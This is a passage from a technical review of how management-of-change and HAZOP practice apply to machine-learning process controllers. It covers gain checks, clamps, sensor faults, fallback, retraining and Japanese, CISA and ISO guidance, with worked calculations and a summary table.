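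The name of a project can influence this decision. "APC upgrade" could mean changing a few gains in a linear controller or replacing it with a neural network. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2023), in *Ambiguous terminology for advanced control systems can impact the perception of risk*, surveyed chemical and process engineers through LinkedIn groups about the terms "advanced control" and "automation and digitalisation". Of 54 respondents, 24 completed the survey. Of those 24, 71% said the terms differed, but they agreed little when they picked descriptions of each from the same list. "Increased safety awareness" was picked by 41% for advanced control and by only 16% for automation and digitalisation.

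If those are shares of 24 people, the gap is about ten people against four. The survey was also about words, not a particular hazard, so it can't show that a name ever led a team to miss a hazard. Jogia and colleagues accept that the effect on safety is hard to quantify. Their concern is still plausible, because a manager who associates a term with safety may approve a lighter review.

One proposal would reserve the term "advanced control system" for processes so automated that no person has the final say or can see the decisions. Oddly, that definition would include a linear predictive controller, which makes its moves every minute without asking anyone, but exclude the learned policy at Yokkaichi, which operators could always stop. An MOC form would be more useful if it recorded what the software learned, from which data, and which setpoints or valves it can change, regardless of what the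 system is called.

### Examining the controller in a HAZOP

The control HAZOP works for a learned model inside a predictive controller, with the same six parts and guide words. A learned policy combines the model and the target selection into one part, so the team can't examine them separately. For a learned optimiser, the team mainly examines the targets and the connection to the controller below it.

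Moving to machine-learning controllers changes the review documents more than the method. The team needs a description of the training data and, if the software learned on a simulator, the simulator's equations and the reward. It can apply guide words to these too. The team might find through PART OF that the data include no winter months, and through OTHER THAN that half the data predate a change to the reactor.

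REVERSE is worth applying to plant records, because accurate records can teach software the wrong sign. Suppose a change in the feed would heat a bed by 10 °C, and the operators respond by lowering the inlet by 4 °C. At a true gain of 1.5, this removes 6 °C, so the bed settles 4 °C hotter than before. The records show a cooler inlet and a hotter bed:

$$K_{\text{apparent}}=\frac{+4}{-4}=-1$$

A simple model fitted to many such episodes would predict that cooling the inlet heats the bed. The timing of the moves or a measurement of the feed property may separate the two effects, but plants often don't measure the property. A step test avoids the problem because engineers change the inlet temperature for reasons unrelated to the bed's temperature. The team should therefore ask how many of the moves in the training data were deliberate tests.

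### Checking the gains

A linear controller with 21 CVs and ten MVs has at most 210 gains. A process engineer who spends two minutes on each gain can check every sign and size in seven hours. The result holds in all conditions because each gain is a fixed number.

In a neural network, a gain is the slope of a prediction, and it changes with the state of the plant:

$$K_{ij}(x)=\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial u_j}(x)$$

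Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for CV number $i$, $u_j$ is MV number $j$, and $x$ stands for all the network's inputs. Testing only a low, middle and high value of each of ten inputs takes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ points. With 210 gains at each point, there are 12.4 million gains to check. That is too many for a person to read, but a computer could calculate them quickly and list every gain with the wrong sign.

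The harder problem is what happens between the points. Suppose a bed's temperature is really $370+1.5u$, where $u$ is the rise in inlet temperature above 344 °C, and a network has learned

$$\hat y=370+1.5\,u+2\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi u}{3}\right)$$

At 344, 347 and 350 °C, the model's prediction and gain are both exactly right. Between those temperatures, the prediction is never off by more than 2 °C, and most engineers would call the model good. But at 346.25 °C the model's gain is about −0.6. If the bed is 3 °C too cold there, a controller that uses the local gain and has no penalty on moves will lower the inlet by about 5 °C and cool the bed by another 7.6 °C. A controller that searches the whole curve is less likely to make this mistake.

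The team can close the gaps if the network's design limits how fast a gain can change. If it changes by at most $L$ per degree, and the test points are $h$ degrees apart, then the gain between them is at least

$$K_{\text{tested}}-\frac{L\,h}{2}$$

In the example, $L$ is about 4.4 per degree. A tested gain of 1.5 guarantees a positive gain between neighbouring test points only if they are less than 0.7 °C apart, which requires ten levels across the 6 °C range instead of three. That spacing would also expose the fault. But testing ten inputs at ten levels each would take ten billion points. The Kawasaki butadiene unit's system uses 363 sensors for prediction, and testing each at three levels would take about $10^{173}$ points.

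A better solution is to build the model so that no gain can leave an approved range, as Pavilion's product did in the 1990s. The reviewers then approve 210 ranges instead of 210 numbers. They can calculate how low a range may safely go. With one MV and no penalty on moves, each cycle multiplies the remaining error by

$$1-\frac{K}{g}$$

where $K$ is the plant's gain and $g$ the model's. If the bed settles between moves, the error shrinks only when $g$ is more than half of $K$. For a bed whose gain could be as high as 2.5, the lower end of the range should therefore be above 1.25.

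A learned policy contains no predicted gains to inspect, but the team can test how each move responds to each reading, for example whether the inlet setpoint falls when the bed reads hotter. An unexpected response isn't always an error, since the policy may be accounting for extra quench that is already on its way. A move in the right direction may still be the wrong size, so most of the evidence has to come from simulations in which the plant responds to the controller's moves. The hand calculation that catches a wrong price in an ordinary controller also works for a learned optimiser in simple cases.

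### Limits and clamps

Clamps carry over because the highest temperature a clamp allows depends on the real bed's gain, $K$, and not on the controller's model. The earlier formula for that temperature therefore holds even if the network is badly trained.

But a learned controller may come without a measurement of $K$. Engineers who fit a linear model get the plant's gains from the step test, whereas a team whose controller learned from old records or a simulator may take the gain from there. Suppose the simulator's gain is 1.2 and the plant's is 1.8. To allow the bed a 10 °C rise, the team sets the clamp 10/1.2 = 8.3 °C above the present inlet temperature. The real bed could then rise by 15 °C, to 385 °C, which is above its alarm. A policy trained on the same simulator would also underestimate the heating, so the controller and its clamp would share the same error. A small plant test of each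 important MV is therefore worthwhile even when the controller doesn't need one.

The formula also gives only the settled temperature, which isn't always the highest. In some catalyst beds, cooling the inlet briefly heats the outlet, because more unreacted feed reaches catalyst that is still hot. Suppose each degree of cooling first raises the outlet by 0.5 °C. A controller holds the inlet 6 °C above its starting point until the bed has warmed by 9 °C, then drops it by 12 °C to the lower clamp. The outlet first rises another 6 °C, to 385 °C, even though every setpoint was within its clamps. A linear controller would account for this response if the step test had found it, and a policy could learn it only if the simulator included it. Limiting the speed of moves lowers the peak, but the process engineer should calculate the worst sequence of moves as well as the worst corner.

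Where a policy moves valves directly, as at Yokkaichi, a clamp limits the valve's opening but not the flow. If the pressure drop across a valve rises by 21%, the flow at the same opening rises by about 10%. The calculation should use the highest pressure the team considers plausible.

The review team can still check the weights and rankings that a predictive controller gives to controlled-variable (CV) limits, whether the controller contains a learned model or sits below a learned optimiser. With a learned policy, the team may have only the penalties in the reward function to check.

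Delay can weaken a penalty further. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. If each minute counts 5% less than the one before, a penalty of 10 points for overheating a bed an hour from now is worth

$$10\times 0.95^{60}\approx 0.46$$

The software would incur that penalty to gain one point now. Reviewers should ask for the discount rate and compare it with how long the slowest hazard in the unit takes to develop.

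Simulation gives some evidence that a policy respects its limits. If the policy breaks no limits in 1,000 random simulated upsets, the chance of a breach in each upset is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At ten upsets a year, that is at most about one breach every 33 years on average. But these figures describe the simulator, and they apply to the plant only if the simulator and its upsets resemble the real ones. Enforcing a limit on the policy's output gives much stronger evidence. In an example about software that recommends operating conditions, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries suggests narrowing the output range, because pushing conditions to the limit to find an optimum can make the plant less stable.

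### Bad inputs and unfamiliar conditions

The tests for flagged, out-of-range and frozen readings run before the controller uses a value, so they carry over to every design. The substitution rules carry over only partly. A policy makes no forecast, so it has no prediction to replace a failed reading. Holding the last value is still possible, but as other readings change, the held value and the current readings may form a combination that never occurred in training.

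Plausible but wrong readings need a larger test for a neural network than for a linear controller. In a linear controller, a thermometer that reads 10 °C low changes the calculated moves by the same amount wherever the unit is running, as long as the same limits are active. In a neural network, the same error may barely change the moves in one state and cause a large move in another. Engineers should therefore repeat the earlier list of one error per reading at many recorded states. With 363 sensors, two directions of error and 1,000 states, the test takes 726,000 runs, or about ten hours at 20 runs a second, and people would need to examine only the largest moves. The test leaves out simultaneous errors. Because 363 sensors form 65,703 pairs, the instrument engineer should choose the pairs that share a card, a cable or a power supply.

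A warning for conditions outside the training data has to cover combinations, which a range check on each input misses. Suppose the records show feed rate and inlet temperature rising and falling together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their distances from average in standard deviations. The combined distance $d$ from the centre of the data is given by

$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

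If the feed rate and temperature are both two standard deviations above average, $d$ is about 2.1, which is ordinary. If the feed rate is two below average and the temperature two above, $d$ is about 8.9. Each reading is within its usual range in both cases, but the plant has probably never run in the second state. The measure works less well when the data form separate clusters, for example from two very different crude oils, because $d$ may be low in the empty space between them.

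According to Himmel and colleagues, models that combine machine learning with physical equations extrapolate better than those fitted to data alone, and Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, can estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. This estimate is a useful warning, but it comes from the same data as the prediction. If a sensor drifted throughout the training period, the estimated uncertainty may be low even though the prediction is wrong.

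The review team also has to decide what happens after a warning. An alarm that leaves the controller running is suitable only if the operator has time to respond. For a reactor, it would be safer to hand control to the fallback automatically when the distance stays above an agreed value.

### Fallback and trips

The watchdog tests carry over because cutting the server's power has the same effect whatever the server was calculating. But a heartbeat shows only that a calculation has finished, and a neural network can return an absurd answer on time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) therefore recommends setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI when outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the principles, and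 they use "operational technology" to mean computers that control physical equipment.

The fallback differs between designs. A company that replaces a linear controller with a learned model could keep the linear one ready, if someone maintains it and crews practise switching to it. A learned optimiser leaves a working predictive controller to fall back on, but that controller may continue towards the optimiser's last target, so the fallback should restore a default target that the team has approved. If a policy took over a manual job, the operators are the only fallback, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills they would need.

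Keeping safety trips separate from the controller carries over completely, though a controller with hundreds of inputs is more likely to use the same temperature sensors as a trip. The review team should compare the controller's list of sensors with the trip's.

The Liaison Council doesn't allow a machine-learning component to have a safety integrity level of 2 or higher. It also distinguishes protection that corrects the component's output, such as a clamp, from a system that makes the plant safe regardless of that output, such as a trip. Engineers must be able to assess the first kind with established functional safety methods. They should be able to do this for a simple clamp, but would have difficulty doing it for a second neural network that checks the first.

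If such a correcting mechanism exists, the council lowers the level of risk avoidance it requires of the learned component. This is sensible, but it makes a wrong clamp more serious, because the clamp fails to protect the plant and the company, relying on it, has tested the controller less.

### Commissioning and retraining

The staged start carries over, though a policy goes through an advisory stage instead of a prediction-only one. Reinforcement learning can in principle continue on the working plant, but the Liaison Council requires tests before operation begins and full verification of any simulator that supplies the data. CISA similarly recommends testing first on purpose-built equipment, then on more realistic systems, before moving to the real plant.

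Retraining needs more attention than an ordinary edit to a controller. Two networks with the same average accuracy can make very different control moves, so having the same inputs, outputs and required accuracy as the old network is a weak argument for treating a retrained one as a replacement in kind.

A good test is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded states and compare their moves. The average difference can hide large disagreements. Over 10,000 states, an average of 0.05 °C could mean a tiny difference in every state, or a difference of 5 °C in 100 states and none in the other 9,900. The team should look at the largest differences and decide which version is right, then repeat the tests for gains, sensor errors and upsets. If only the controller has changed, the clamps don't need to be recalculated, because they depend on the plant.

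Machine-learning software can also change while it is running. Himmel and colleagues distinguish learning before a controller runs, between runs and during operation. A controller that learns during operation may differ from the version the team reviewed a week earlier, and no single event triggers a management of change (MOC) review. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, but also validating them in simulation before deployment. A company can do both if it trains a copy of the controller and installs each new version as a separate change. Engineers should keep the previous version so they can restore it.

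The opposite risk is that the plant changes and nobody retrains the controller. The Liaison Council requires companies to consider in advance how often a model should be updated, or what should prompt an update, and how to test it. They should update it after changes to equipment or operating procedures. In its advice on software that detects early signs of faults, the council adds that removing neighbouring equipment can matter because it changes the sunlight and wind on the unit. An MOC for that removal might never reach the control engineer. The warning seems relevant to a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where weather already disturbs the process.

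Vendors may retrain controllers remotely. In 1991, Jones advised "the utmost caution" about suppliers who diagnosed and adjusted a plant's computers remotely. HSE expects a company to justify remote diagnostic access, assess its risks and protect safety functions from unauthorised changes. The same rules would suit a vendor that sends a new neural network every month, and someone at the plant should test and install each one.

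### How much of this is new

A sceptical control engineer could object that a learned model inside a constrained predictive controller is just another nonlinear model and needs little new review, because refineries have dealt with most of these problems before. Nonlinear predictive controllers were in use by 1999, and inferentials could always fail outside their data. Jones's 1991 paper listed incorrect knowledge and reasoning that breaks down in unexpected situations among the ways that "intelligent systems" can fail.

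The objection holds for some controllers. Engineers can closely examine a learned inferential with three inputs, because testing every combination of 20 levels per input takes only 8,000 points. A learned correction to a linear model is also manageable if the software keeps every gain in an approved range. In both cases, the predictive controller still has hard limits on its MVs and keeps its priorities in a file that people can read.

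A learned model may be safer than the linear one it replaces. Suppose a bed's true gain varies between 1.2 and 2.5, and the linear model assumes a constant gain of 1.5. When the true gain is 2.5, a controller using the linear model with no penalty on moves would turn an error of 3 °C into one of 2 °C in the other direction. With a learned model that stayed within 10% of the true gain, the remaining error would be about 0.3 °C.

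The objection fails for a network with hundreds of inputs and no bounds on its gains. A wrong gain in a linear controller is present every day, so operators have a good chance of noticing it during commissioning, whereas a network may be wrong only in a rare state that first occurs three years later. The objection also doesn't cover a policy, which has no separate model and may have no enforced limits on its CVs. How much new review a controller needs therefore depends more on how many inputs it has and whether anything bounds its behaviour than on whether it uses machine learning.

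### What the guidance asks for

Japan's plant guidelines are the most specific, but they are not law. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency circulated the revised version as advice in a notice to local authorities, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). In their slides, METI and its partner ministries expected AI mainly to support human decisions for the time being. The OECD's catalogue entry for the plant guidelines, *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン*, also describes a newer, broader Japanese document, version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, from March 2026. Those guidelines encourage companies in general to recognise the risks of AI and take voluntary measures.

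ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report on AI and functional safety. Engineers can use it to set acceptance criteria for AI models, design supervisory safety systems and plan virtual and physical tests. An annex discusses how IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, applies to AI. Technical reports give information but don't set requirements. A successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is intended to add them.

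The principles from CISA and its partners are voluntary too. They advise companies to first consider whether an established technology would do the job, and to add the AI system's new failure states to existing safety procedures. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Their hardest recommendation to apply in process control is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. A controller that runs once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. CISA offers a more practical version, in which safety thresholds, other sensors or a change of state prompt a person to intervene. On the hydrotreater, the controller could move the inlet temperature freely within 2 °C of an agreed value and would need an operator's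 approval to move it further.

The guidance from Japan and from CISA's group supports fallback, testing and controlled updates, but it doesn't explain how to inspect a network's gains or size a clamp. The table therefore combines the published advice with inferences from how the three designs work.

| Review step | Carries over? | Needs added evidence? | What evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a review | Yes | A little | What the software learned, from which data, and what it can change |
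| Control HAZOP | Yes, but a policy has no separate model to examine | Yes | Records of the training data, simulator and reward |
| Inspecting gains | Learned model: only with few inputs or bounded gains. Policy: no. Optimiser: only in the controller below | Yes | Approved gain ranges; responses at many states; targets checked by hand |
| Clamps and speed limits | Yes | A little | Gains measured on the plant; the worst sequence of moves |
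| CV limits and priorities | Learned model: yes. Policy: not if they are only penalties. Optimiser: yes, in the controller below | Yes, for a policy | Enforced output limits; simulated upsets; the discount rate |
| Flagged and frozen inputs | Yes, but a policy has no prediction to substitute | A little | Tests of each substitute value |
| Plausible but wrong inputs | Partly | Yes | Each sensor error repeated at many recorded states |
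| Unfamiliar conditions | Partly | Yes | A warning that covers combinations of inputs, and a tested response to it |
| Watchdog and fallback | Yes | A little | Thresholds for handing over; default targets; crews in practice |
| Separate trips | Yes | No, beyond the usual check for shared sensors | The controller's inputs compared with the trip's |
| Staged start | Yes, with an advisory stage for a policy | Yes | A simulator checked against the plant |
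| Later changes | Yes, and retraining counts as a change | Yes | Old and new versions compared state by state, with the earlier tests repeated |
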